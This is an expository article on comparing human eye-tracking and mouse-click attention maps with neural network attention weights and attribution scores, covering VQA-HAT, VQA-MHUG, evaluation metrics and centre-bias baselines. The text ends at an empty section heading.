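# Human gaze and eye-tracking data as a reference for model attention and attribution

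## What is compared: human looking and model importance scores

Eye-tracking data show where people's eyes rest while they read a text or look at an image, and for how long. Since 2016, researchers have compared these data with importance scores from neural networks that process the same texts and images. The scores are meant to measure how much each word or image patch mattered to the network. Some researchers want to know whether a model approaches a task as people do. Others use the human data as a reference and judge explanation methods by how closely their output matches it.

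Suppose a photograph shows a crowded street, and the question is "What colour is the umbrella?" A person answering it will probably glance at a few faces, find the umbrella and keep looking at it. Eye-tracking data from that person can be made into a map of the picture that is bright over the umbrella. A vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and produces text) splits the same photograph into small patches, and a researcher can get an importance score for each patch as the model produces the word "red". These scores form a second map, and the researcher then calculates how closely the two maps agree.

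For text, the units compared are words rather than patches. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) plots the eye movements of two people reading "The soundtrack alone is worth the price of admission". One reads to the end and then jumps back to "alone", while the other goes back over the second half several times. Combining all readers' pauses gives each word's share of the reading time, which can be compared with an importance score for that word from a language model.

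### From eye movements to maps and reading times

Most eye trackers today are video cameras that film the eye. Software finds the pupil in each frame and calculates the direction of gaze, after a calibration in which the participant looks at targets in fixed positions on the screen. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that the result is an estimate, because the pupil's centre can shift when the pupil shrinks, which changes the computed gaze even though the eye has not moved. In a good laboratory the error is small. For *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 360 people 1,000 times a second as they read newspaper articles. The average calibration error was 0.24 degrees of visual angle, or about 0.7 letter widths on their screen.

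When people read, their eyes stop on one spot, take in detail, and jump to the next. The stops are called fixations and the jumps saccades. An algorithm has to separate the two in the recorded gaze positions. One published rule that Hooge and colleagues cite counts a movement as a saccade if it is faster than 30 degrees per second and also passes thresholds for acceleration and distance. Other thresholds can change the number and duration of fixations found in the same recording. The average fixation in OneStop lasted 192 milliseconds, while *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, which simulates a reader, takes 200 to 250 milliseconds as the usual range.

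Reading researchers measure time spent on a word in several ways. First fixation duration is the length of the first pause on the word. Gaze duration is the time from when the eye enters the word until it first leaves, and total fixation duration also includes every later return. Berzak and colleagues report averages of 194, 215 and 307 milliseconds respectively for the words that readers fixated, so returns make up a good part of the total. Readers skipped 36% of the words. With word frequency and predictability controlled for, each extra letter added about 13 milliseconds to total fixation duration but nothing to first fixation duration. Comparing model scores with total fixation duration therefore partly compares them with word length.

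Hollenstein and Beinborn use relative fixation duration, the total time a reader fixates on a word divided by the total for the sentence. If a reader spends 300 of 1,500 milliseconds on "soundtrack", the word gets 0.2. This removes differences in reading speed, and averaging over readers reduces the effect of individual eye movements such as the jump back to "alone". A word scores zero for any reader who skips it, whether she ignored it or guessed it from the context.

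To make a human attention map for an image, the researcher puts a blurred spot on every fixation and adds up the spots of all viewers. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses the usual spot, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. One degree is roughly the size of the area that the eye sees sharply, and the blur also allows for tracker error. In MIT300, a benchmark of 300 photographs, one degree is about 35 pixels. For each photograph, 39 people looked for two seconds, long enough for four to six fixations each, so one map combines about 160 to 230 spots. The map no longer shows the order of the fixations, and the chosen width of the blur can change some scores substantially.

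Laboratory eye tracking is slow and expensive, so many datasets record mouse clicks or movements instead. In *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017), participants see a blurred image and click to reveal small round areas at full sharpness, which roughly imitates sharp central and blurred peripheral vision. In SALICON, a dataset of 20,000 images, the sharp area follows the cursor continuously. Kim and colleagues ran ten online experiments and found that clicks approximate fixations well on photographs, charts, and web pages, and best when people have a definite task. Because choosing where to click is slower and more deliberate than moving the eyes, they call the result an importance map. Borji (2018), in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, describes mouse data as a noisy stand-in for attention.

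### Attention weights and attributions

Most current language and vision-language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words, pieces of words or image patches) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each token by mixing in information from the others. Its output for each token is a sum of "value vectors", one per token, each multiplied by an attention weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like shares of attention. When drawn over a picture, they can be misread as a record of which parts the model used.

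*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) shows that attention weight is only one of three factors that are multiplied to give a token's contribution to the layer's output. The other two are the length of the token's value vector relative to the output and the cosine of the angle between the two. Say one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3. If both point in the direction of the output, the first adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.3, so the token with much less attention contributes more. To test this on real models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone blanked out the tokens that each of four measures ranked highest and checked how much worse the model then predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and the full product was the best.

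In some vision-language models the gap is very wide. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that in seven of ten models a few image tokens, called sinks, absorb much of the attention whatever the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, about four tokens per image held 66% of the attention that went to the image. When the researchers edited the model so that these tokens no longer attracted this attention, about 99% of the answers stayed the same, but the peak of the attention map fell on the object in question in 47% of images, up from none. The raw map would match human gaze poorly and the edited one would match it much better, even though the model gives nearly the same answers in both cases. The correction does not suit every model, because in Google's Gemma-4 models the sink tokens do affect the output.

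An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Gradient saliency measures how strongly the output changes when each input changes slightly, while erasure methods delete a word or cover a patch and measure the effect. An attribution is meant to cover the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step of mixing in one layer. The two can therefore disagree when a heavily weighted token has a tiny value vector, or when later layers discard what an earlier one mixed in.

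### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes its explanation at face value.

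Agreement with gaze can show only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people cannot see how the model reasons, and human gold labels because they reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. The same rule applies to gaze recordings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such human knowledge is independent of the model. If a network recognises animals by the texture of the background, for example, a faithful map will highlight the background and score badly against gaze, while a method that outlines the animal whatever the network does will score well.

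Even for plausibility, gaze is indirect evidence. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives "The model focuses on what a human would focus on" as an example of an expectation that a plausible explanation should meet, but participants in an eye-tracking study don't judge explanations. To find out whether an explanation convinces people, a researcher has to show it to them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to single human reference explanations because several different ones may be valid. An average gaze map has a similar weakness because it combines the gaze of people who looked in different places. Researchers also disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing at all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue.

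Faithfulness has no comparable reference. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Deletion tests are a common proxy. One version removes the words an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes (comprehensiveness). Another keeps only those words and checks whether the output stays the same (sufficiency).

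### The scores

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Here is an invented example for the sentence "I never trusted his advice".

| Word | Letters | Human share of reading time (rank) | Model score (rank) | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0.04 (5) | 0.10 (4) | 1 |
| never | 5 | 0.28 (2) | 0.35 (1) | 1 |
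| trusted | 7 | 0.32 (1) | 0.20 (3) | 4 |
| his | 3 | 0.10 (4) | 0.05 (5) | 1 |
| advice | 6 | 0.26 (3) | 0.30 (2) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For n words without ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Ranking the words by number of letters matches the human order more closely than the model's ranking does. Only "never" and "advice" swap places, so the sum is 2 and the coefficient is 0.9.

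Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the sizes of the shares as well as their order. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q) = Σ P × log₂(P/Q), which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates P. KL becomes very large when Q is almost zero somewhere that P is not. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and adding half of KL(P, M) to half of KL(Q, M). It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. For the five words, the divergence from the human shares is about 0.03 for the model and about 0.004 for word length converted to shares, so word length is again the closer match.

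Normalised scanpath saliency is used for images. The researcher subtracts the mean of the model's map from every pixel, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results at the points where people fixated. A score of 0 is chance, and a score of 1 means that the map's values at those points were, on average, one standard deviation above its mean.

Bits per fixation, also called information gain, measure how well a map predicts the next fixation. The map has to be a probability distribution over the image, and the score is the average, over all fixations, of log₂(probability under the model) − log₂(probability under a baseline). One bit means that the model gave the fixated spots twice the probability that the baseline did. The score depends heavily on the baseline. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2014) used a uniform map, on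 which every spot is equally likely. Against that baseline, a map built from other viewers' fixations on the same image gained 2.1 bits per fixation, which is just over four times the baseline probability. A map built only from fixations on *other* images gained 0.89 bits, or 42% as much. Much of that gain comes from centre bias, the tendency of people to look at the middle of an image. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021), a model that predicts fixations, therefore uses an image-independent centre bias as its baseline, so that only gains beyond it count.

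A score for agreement between model importance and human gaze needs a baseline, which is the score a simple predictor gets without doing the task. For text, the weakest baseline comes from shuffling the model's importance scores. Hollenstein and Beinborn got a correlation of 0.00 this way, while word length alone correlated with human reading times at 0.69 and 0.75 in their two collections of texts. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be well above the shuffled baseline but below what word length achieves.

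It also needs a measure of how well people match one another, because they do not agree perfectly, and a model that matches people equally well has little left to gain. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated both for MIT300. Higher is better for the first two scores, and lower is better for Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Map used as the prediction | Normalised scanpath saliency | Information gain over centre, bits per fixation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
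|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of viewers (extrapolated) | 3.29 | 2.50 | 0 |
| One other viewer | 1.65 | −8.49 | 6.19 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.92 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Fixations from a different image | 0.49 | −6.90 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.00 | −1.24 | 2.09 |

One person's fixations predict other people's much better than a central blob does when scored by normalised scanpath saliency, but the blob does far better on the other two scores. One viewer's handful of fixations leaves most of the map near zero, and the logarithm heavily penalises every fixation that lands there. Borji notes that model rankings often differ between scores for similar reasons. A model with a scanpath saliency score of 2 would beat a single viewer but fall far short of what many viewers together can predict, so "human level" means little unless a study states whether it compared the model with one viewer or many.

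### Three questions behind one score

Researchers have used agreement with gaze to answer three different questions. One is whether the model resembles people. Gaze is direct evidence for this, but the score tests both the model and the method used to produce its importance map, so either could cause a low score. A model that resembles people more closely is also not necessarily more accurate. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared three kinds of network on questions about film plots. The most accurate was a transformer called XLNet, but its attention matched human readers' gaze less closely than an older recurrent network's did.

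People's reactions to an explanation show whether it convinces them. A map could closely match their gaze and still fail to convince them, for instance because it includes the faces they glanced at before looking at the umbrella.

Testing whether the model uses the right evidence requires an experiment on the model. For example, a researcher can change the umbrella in the image to blue and ask the question again. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the umbrella's colour drove it. If the model still answers "red", it relied on something else, however closely its attention map resembles a human one. This experiment shows what evidence the model used, but the researcher needs a separate standard to judge what it *should* have used.

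## Uncovering blurred images to answer questions: the VQA-HAT maps of 2016

In visual question answering (VQA), a person or a model answers a question about an image in words. The first large set of human attention maps for this task was collected with computer mice rather than eye trackers. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave blurred photographs to about 800 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to sharpen the parts that help to answer a question. They named the dataset VQA-HAT, for "human attention", and compared its maps with the attention maps of two VQA networks. The networks' maps matched the human ones less well than a plain blob in the centre of the image did.

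### Three ways to collect a map

A worker started with a blurry version of the whole picture, which showed roughly what was where. Dragging the mouse over a region sharpened it, and repeated passes sharpened it further. The human attention map records how much she sharpened each part. For one picture of a game, the maps covered the floor when the question was "What type is the surface?", and the player and racket when it was "Which game is being played?"

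Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the simplest, workers saw a blurred image and a question, and typed an answer. Many stopped sharpening too early, especially on counting and yes/no questions. If the picture had three players, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and miss the third. The second version fixed this by also giving workers the correct answer, so they kept searching until they had found everything it referred to. They had to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. The third version also showed the original sharp image. In principle this should have given the most accurate maps, but workers found it unnatural to imagine what someone who had never seen the original would need.

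To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the questions.

| What the first group worked from | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2% |
| No sharpening task (second group saw the original image) | 80.0% |

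They chose the version with the answer, which scored within 1.3 points of the original image. It is hard to say how much of the 78.7% comes from the sharpened regions, because Das and colleagues give no score for a fully blurred image, and people can answer some questions from the blur alone, such as whether a photograph shows day or night. The test also doesn't penalize sharpening too much. If workers had sharpened the whole picture, the second group would have scored about 80%. Only the instruction and the payment per task, which rewards speed, kept the maps small. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that workers who sharpen irrelevant regions add noise to the maps.

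The final dataset came from roughly 20,000 paid tasks. It covers 58,475 of the 248,349 question-image pairs in the VQA training set and 1,374 of the 121,512 in the validation set. Each of these validation pairs has maps from three people, so Das and colleagues could measure how well people agree with each other.

### Networks, people and a saliency model on a 14 by 14 grid

The two networks were the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, which led the public VQA Challenge at the time. Both learned their attention only by training to answer questions correctly, without any human maps. The co-attention network produces separate maps for the question's words, its phrases and the whole question, so the two networks gave four maps to test.

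Das and colleagues shrank every map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells by attention, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each network's ranking and the human one. They used ranks because a single setting can make an attention map more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order of the cells.

For comparison, they added a saliency model, which predicts where people will look in a picture. Judd, Ehinger and colleagues had trained it on the eye movements of 15 viewers over 1,003 images (*Learning to Predict Where Humans Look*, 2009). Neither the viewers nor the model was given a question. The right-hand column below is part of the centre-bias check.

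| Map compared with a worker's map | Rank correlation, all validation maps | Rank correlation, off-centre maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | – |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention network, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention network, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.458 | – |
| Judd saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
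| Another person | 0.623 | – |

A model that did not receive the question came nearly twice as close to the human maps as networks that answered it. Das and colleagues concluded that the VQA models of the time seemed to attend to different parts of the image than people did.

The 2016 paper also noted that the more accurate network (62.1% of answers correct, against 58.9%) matched people slightly better. The 2025 paper on artificial datasets repeats this as a general rule, but the evidence comes from two networks, and the more accurate network's word-level map scored slightly lower than the other network's.

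### The centre-bias check

Much of the Judd model's score comes from centre bias, as its maps correlated with the central blob at 0.877. The human maps also correlated with the blob, at 0.458. Das and colleagues suggest that the human maps favour the centre because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs and tended to ask about prominent things, which are often in the middle.

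To remove the effect, they discarded every human map that correlated positively with the blob and scored the models again on the rest. Judd's model fell from 0.497 to −0.063, below all four network maps, and the co-attention network's whole-question map now scored highest, at 0.114.

This supports the modest claim that, when the evidence for an answer lies away from the centre, the networks' maps contain a little information about where it is that a model that isn't given the question lacks. But Judd's model was almost bound to score lower after the filtering. The filter removes the human maps that resemble a central blob, so any model whose maps do resemble one has to score badly on what remains.

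A partial correlation would be fairer, because it keeps all the maps and subtracts what both sides share with the blob. As a rough illustration, one can treat the three published averages as if they came from a single image. Judd's model then keeps a correlation with the human maps of

(0.497 − 0.877 × 0.458) / √((1 − 0.877²) × (1 − 0.458²)) ≈ 0.22.

So it probably predicts something about the human maps beyond their centre bias. Whether the networks predict more is unclear, because Das and colleagues don't report how strongly the network maps correlate with the blob.

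The networks lost most of their agreement too. The Stacked Attention Network went from 0.249 to 0.038, which suggests that much of its original score also came from questions about things in the middle. Das and colleagues give no human agreement score for the reduced set, so it is hard to tell how bad 0.038 or 0.114 is. They also don't say how many maps remained after filtering. The networks' standard errors grew from 0.004 to between 0.010 and 0.012, which would fit a set roughly a sixth to a ninth of the original size if the scores were as spread out as before.

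The preprint and the published paper contain the same numbers, but Das and colleagues interpreted this check differently in each. In the preprint, they called it "promising" that the trends among the networks stayed the same, although only the top-ranked map kept its place and the other three changed order. In the published version, they wrote that the check confirmed their main finding, that networks and people attend to different regions.

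### A network that scored above human agreement

Researchers could also use VQA-HAT to train a network directly on human maps. Qiao, Dong and Xu (2018), in *Exploring Human-Like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, built the Human Attention Network, which takes an image and a question and predicts which regions a worker would sharpen. It combines the question with the image features in each of the 196 cells and produces several rough maps, called glimpses. A recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, merges the glimpses, and a final layer turns the result into a single map. Training reduced the squared difference between this map and the worker's.

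On the validation pairs, the network's maps correlated with those of the three workers at 0.668 on average, compared with 0.623 for human agreement. Qiao and colleagues tried one to four glimpses and got 0.536, 0.656, 0.668 and 0.553. They chose three glimpses using the same validation maps as for the final result, which inflates the score somewhat, although the version with two glimpses also exceeded human agreement.

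Centre bias may account for part of this success. When Qiao and colleagues averaged three glimpses instead of merging them with the recurrent network, the score dropped to 0.411. The full network's final layer has separate weights for each cell of the grid, so it can learn more easily than plain averaging that workers usually sharpen the middle, whatever the picture. Qiao and colleagues did not repeat the 2016 centre-bias check, so the size of the effect is unknown.

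A network can agree with people better than they agree with each other. Each worker's map mixes what most people would sharpen with individual accidents, such as a stroke that went too far. A network trained on tens of thousands of maps can learn the common part, while the accidents largely cancel out. The agreement between two single human maps is therefore not an upper limit on how well a network can agree with people.

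Simple test theory, the statistics of noisy measurements, gives an idea of where the limit might lie. The following is an illustration and not a result from either paper. Write one person's map as X = T + E, where T is the average map that an unlimited number of people would produce and E is this person's deviation from it. If the deviations are unrelated to T and to each other, two people's maps have only T in common, and their correlation equals T's share of the variance:

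var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)) = 0.623.

The correlation between the perfect average map T and one person's map is the square root of this share, √0.623 ≈ 0.79. The Human Attention Network's 0.668 is well below that. Similarly, the average of just two other people's maps would score about 0.69. The network therefore did better than one other person's map, but probably no better than the average of two. The calculation treats a mean of rank correlations over many images as one ordinary correlation, so the second decimal means little.

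Part of the disagreement between people may also come from the scoring. A worker leaves many cells untouched, and these all tie for last place. Das and colleagues broke ties by adding tiny random numbers to the human maps, which puts the untouched cells in a random order. If a worker left half the grid untouched, two identical copies of her map would score only about 0.88 (1 − 0.5³) after separate random tie-breaking. With three quarters untouched, they would score about 0.58. Das and colleagues averaged over three rounds of tie-breaking, which makes the score more stable but doesn't raise it.

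Qiao and colleagues then used their network to make maps for every question-image pair in VQA v2.0, a larger and more balanced version of the dataset, and trained a VQA model both to match these maps and to answer correctly. Its accuracy rose 0.15 points, from 61.84% to 61.99%, and a version with one glimpse gained 0.11 points. They conclude that human-like attention helps, but they report no repeated training runs, and differences this small could come from chance variation between runs. In the 2017 journal version of their study, Das and colleagues also report better answers after training on the human maps.

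### Newer models on the same maps

Both networks from 2016 are obsolete, but researchers still use the VQA-HAT maps. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, two openly available vision-language models. Their method searches for a small region that makes the model's answer much less likely when removed, and likely again when restored to a blurred image. The resulting maps correlated with the human ones at −0.201 and −0.195, so the cells that people had sharpened tended to rank slightly lower in the models' maps than the other cells.

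In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) made importance maps for Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, in six ways and got very different scores. Raw attention weights, averaged over all layers, scored 0.015, and the other methods ranged from −0.153 to 0.250. The highest score came from Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, which weights attention by gradients and gives later layers more influence. The model was the same throughout, so the spread comes entirely from the explanation methods. Shen suspects that the negative scores of Xing and colleagues are also an artefact, because their search favours sparse, pixelated maps.

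The 0.250 is not neutral evidence about Qwen either, because GLIMPSE was partly fitted to human maps. Shen reports the settings that gave the best scores, and without the extra weight on later layers the score fell to −0.167. Even with this fitting, GLIMPSE scored no better than the 2016 networks and far below the 0.458 of a central blob. The comparison is rough, because Shen used only open-ended questions with at least three human maps and averaged those maps, though averaging should, if anything, have made a high score easier to reach.

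### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the regions that people sharpen are sufficient for answering, necessary, or both. If the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and a map covering the cat is sufficient, so is every larger region that contains it, up to the whole image. Sufficiency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the human map to a much bigger one.

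One could ask instead for the smallest sufficient region, in which every part is necessary. Das and colleagues consider this ill-posed for pixels. If someone blacks out random pixels of the cat, people will probably still recognise it, so none of those pixels was necessary. The question might make sense for larger units, such as objects or their parts, but Das and colleagues leave open which units to use.

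The test with a second group of people examined only whether the sharpened regions were sufficient for answering the question, and even then the rest of the image remained visible as a blur. To test whether those regions were necessary, one would blur them, leave the rest of the image sharp, and see whether people could still answer.

Shen ran both kinds of test on Qwen, using the human maps to choose which patches to remove from the image or restore to a blurred copy. The score is the model's average confidence in its original answer as patches are removed or restored, scaled to 0 for the blurred image and 1 for the intact one. As the top 30% of patches were removed, confidence averaged 0.589 with the human maps, 0.617 with GLIMPSE and 0.72 to 0.90 with the other methods. As the top 30% were restored, it averaged 0.502 with the human maps, 0.424 with GLIMPSE and 0.13 to 0.32 with the other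 methods.

By this measure, the regions that people had sharpened mattered more to Qwen's answers than the regions any explanation method picked out. Qwen appears to rely on much of what people consider relevant, and the explanation methods seem to miss some of it. A low correlation, such as 0.25 or −0.15, may therefore reflect the explanation method more than the model.

Sometimes, though, a model can answer from different evidence than people use. For the question "What type of court is this?", the human map focused on the tennis player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. Qwen correctly answered that it was a clay court. The two maps correlated negatively, but the surface is surely at least as good a clue as the player. When any of several regions is enough to answer a question, the human map shows the one people happened to choose, and a model that uses another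 gets a lower score.

### Choosing to uncover a region and looking at it

The workers who made the final maps already knew the answer, while the networks had to find it. Das and colleagues call the workers' task verification rather than question answering. In the earlier umbrella example, a worker who knows that the answer is "red" can go straight to the umbrella without first glancing at faces. This difference in task could explain some of the mismatch between the human and network maps.

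The blur also influences what people uncover. Colours and large shapes remain visible through it, so a worker may recognise a red patch as an umbrella and not bother to sharpen it. Her map would then leave out something she looked at and used. The map also keeps any region she sharpened while searching, even if she found nothing there.

VQA-HAT is therefore closer to a set of rationales, or regions that people deliberately mark as evidence, than to a record of gaze. This could help in judging whether a model used relevant evidence, because the instruction to sharpen as little as possible discourages people from uncovering regions they don't need. But it makes the dataset less suitable for testing whether a model attends to an image as people do, which requires eye movements recorded while people work out the answer. *VQA-MHUG* (2021) later supplied these recordings.

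## Eye tracking on both question and image: VQA-MHUG and AiR-D

*VQA-MHUG*, which Ekta Sood and colleagues published in 2021, contains people's eye movements over both the question and the image as they answered questions about images. AiR-D, a dataset from the University of Minnesota, covers only the image, but it separates the gaze of people who answered correctly from that of people who answered incorrectly, and it lists the objects each question requires. Both groups used their recordings to test whether attention that resembles human gaze, or falls on the required objects, is associated with better answers.

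### Reading the question, then searching the image

The 49 participants in VQA-MHUG read a question on the screen, moved on once they had understood it, and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. The dataset covers 3,990 question-image pairs from the validation set of VQA v2.0, each with recordings from three people. The researchers made a map of each person's gaze on the image by putting the usual one-degree spot on every fixation, then averaged the three maps.

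Instead of sampling at random, the researchers chose question-image pairs that are easy for people but hard for machines, and balanced them over 12 types of reasoning, such as counting, naming colours and reading text in the picture. They also scored each pair's difficulty by how well two VQA models performed on it. Only eight participants were native English speakers, though all the others spoke English at an advanced level.

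To check that the maps cover the relevant evidence, the researchers used them to mask 300 images, leaving mainly the regions people had looked at. Two new viewers answered 62.43% of the questions correctly from the masked images, compared with 63.87% for the participants who had seen the full images, so the looked-at regions seem to be nearly sufficient for answering. However, the sampling error on the two viewers' accuracy is about two points, assuming both answered all 300 questions, so the check could have missed a real loss of several points. The check also had no control mask, such as one of the same size in the centre of the image, so it's unclear how many questions people could have answered from any large patch, or by guessing.

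### Gaze maps against mouse maps

*VQA-MHUG* also compares its maps with three other datasets. None of its images were in AiR-D, so the researchers showed their own participants 195 question-image pairs from AiR-D.

| Source of the map | Recorded with | Rank correlation with VQA-MHUG | Rank correlation with a central blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another VQA-MHUG participant | Eye tracker | 0.769 | 0.473 |
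| AiR-D | Eye tracker | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | Mouse | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse | 0.612 | 0.339 |

The two mouse datasets, SALICON and VQA-HAT, match the gaze recordings less well than AiR-D does. VQA-HAT's last place is surprising because its workers had the same questions as the VQA-MHUG participants, while people in SALICON explored the image without a question. One likely reason is that each SALICON map pools dozens of people, so individual variation largely averages out.

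Individual noise may explain much of VQA-HAT's shortfall too. Two workers' maps for the same question correlated at only 0.623 in the 2016 study, so a worker's map resembles a stranger's gaze (0.612) almost as closely as it resembles another worker's map. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two agreement figures:

0.612 / √(0.623 × 0.769) ≈ 0.88.

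This is only an illustration, since the 0.623 comes from a different set of questions and centre bias raises all three numbers. But it suggests that a map averaged over many mouse users would look fairly similar to one averaged over many eye-tracked viewers.

Mouse-tracking and eye-tracking maps would not be identical. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on the same 700 images, which people viewed without a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between one participant's map and everyone else's was 0.54 for eye tracking and 0.43 for online mouse users. Pooling more mouse users brought their map closer to that of 15 eye-tracked viewers, but the improvement levelled off at about 40 or 50 users. Averaging doesn't remove the remaining difference, which is systematic. Mouse users gave less attention to text and emotional faces, and more to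 things one can touch or taste. The two methods disagreed most in the background.

Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that mouse data are good enough for training models that predict gaze but less reliable for ranking them. The small differences between the 2016 networks on VQA-HAT therefore deserve little weight. The gap between those networks and the human workers is much larger, so the use of mouse data is less likely to explain it.

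Gaze maps also depend on the procedure. In *Which Experimental Design is Better Suited for VQA Tasks?*, Vriend, Vidyapu and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 12 people who saw questions and images in different orders. When the question appeared both before and after the image, a larger share of fixations landed on the object it asked about than when the question appeared only before. AiR-D repeats the question but VQA-MHUG doesn't, which may be one reason the two datasets don't agree even more closely.

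### How the researchers extracted attention from five models

The five models in *VQA-MHUG* won or came second in the VQA Challenges from 2017 to 2020, but all are now obsolete. Their attention weights are in different places, so the researchers had to extract them in different ways.

Pythia and MFB compute one weight per word, combine the weighted question with the image, and then compute one weight per part of the image. Both sets of weights can be used directly. BAN has a single table with a weight for every pair of word and image region. The weight of a word or region is the sum of all its entries in the table.

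MCAN is a transformer with several layers of attention for both the question and the image. The researchers used only the last set of weights, which condense all the words into one vector and all the image features into another. By that stage, the vector at the position of "umbrella" also contains information from the other words, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on the word "umbrella". In *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2023) mention this mixing as a reason to use the first layer instead.

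Four of the models use region features, for which an object detector draws boxes around likely objects and the model weights the boxes. The fifth, a version of MCAN with grid features, weights the cells of a regular grid. To compare the models, the researchers projected all weights back onto the image and shrank the maps to 14 by 14 cells. They trained each model 12 times and averaged the results of the nine most accurate runs.

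| Model | Image features | Accuracy | Rank correlation with gaze, image | Rank correlation with gaze, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | Grid cells | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, region | Object boxes | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | Object boxes | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | Object boxes | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | Object boxes | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Among the four models with object boxes, the more accurate ones match human gaze on the image more closely. But the grid version of MCAN has the best accuracy and the lowest agreement. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found something similar for XLNet on reading comprehension questions.

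The two versions of MCAN share an architecture, so the drop from 0.602 to 0.509 probably comes more from the features than from how the model reasons. People mostly look at objects, and a model with object boxes can't put its weight anywhere else, so the detector supplies some of the agreement before the model has processed the question. Giving every box the same weight and scoring the resulting map would show how much, but *VQA-MHUG* doesn't include this baseline. A grid model can put weight anywhere in the image, and since each cell's vector also carries information from the surrounding area, the model can pick up an object from a cell next to it.

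The central blob is a useful baseline, but its score of 0.473 isn't quite comparable with the model scores. The researchers compared the blob with single participants' maps and the models with averages of three, which are less noisy and therefore easier to match. The test theory used for VQA-HAT gives the averaged maps a reliability of 3 × 0.769 / (1 + 2 × 0.769) ≈ 0.91, which should raise correlations with them by a factor of √(0.91/0.769) ≈ 1.09. The blob would then score about 0.51, the same as the grid version of MCAN, and another person's map would score about 0.84. On this rough estimate, the most accurate model matches human gaze no better than the blob does, and the best-matching model scores only 0.09 higher.

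Agreement on the question is much lower. BAN's negative score means it tended to give more weight to words that people spent less time on. There is no figure for how well two readers agree, and no word-length baseline. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's texts, word length alone correlated with reading times at 0.69 or more, so Pythia's 0.251 is probably well below what word length alone would score here. MCAN's near-zero score could also reflect the mixing of words in earlier layers.

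### Does reading like a person lead to better answers?

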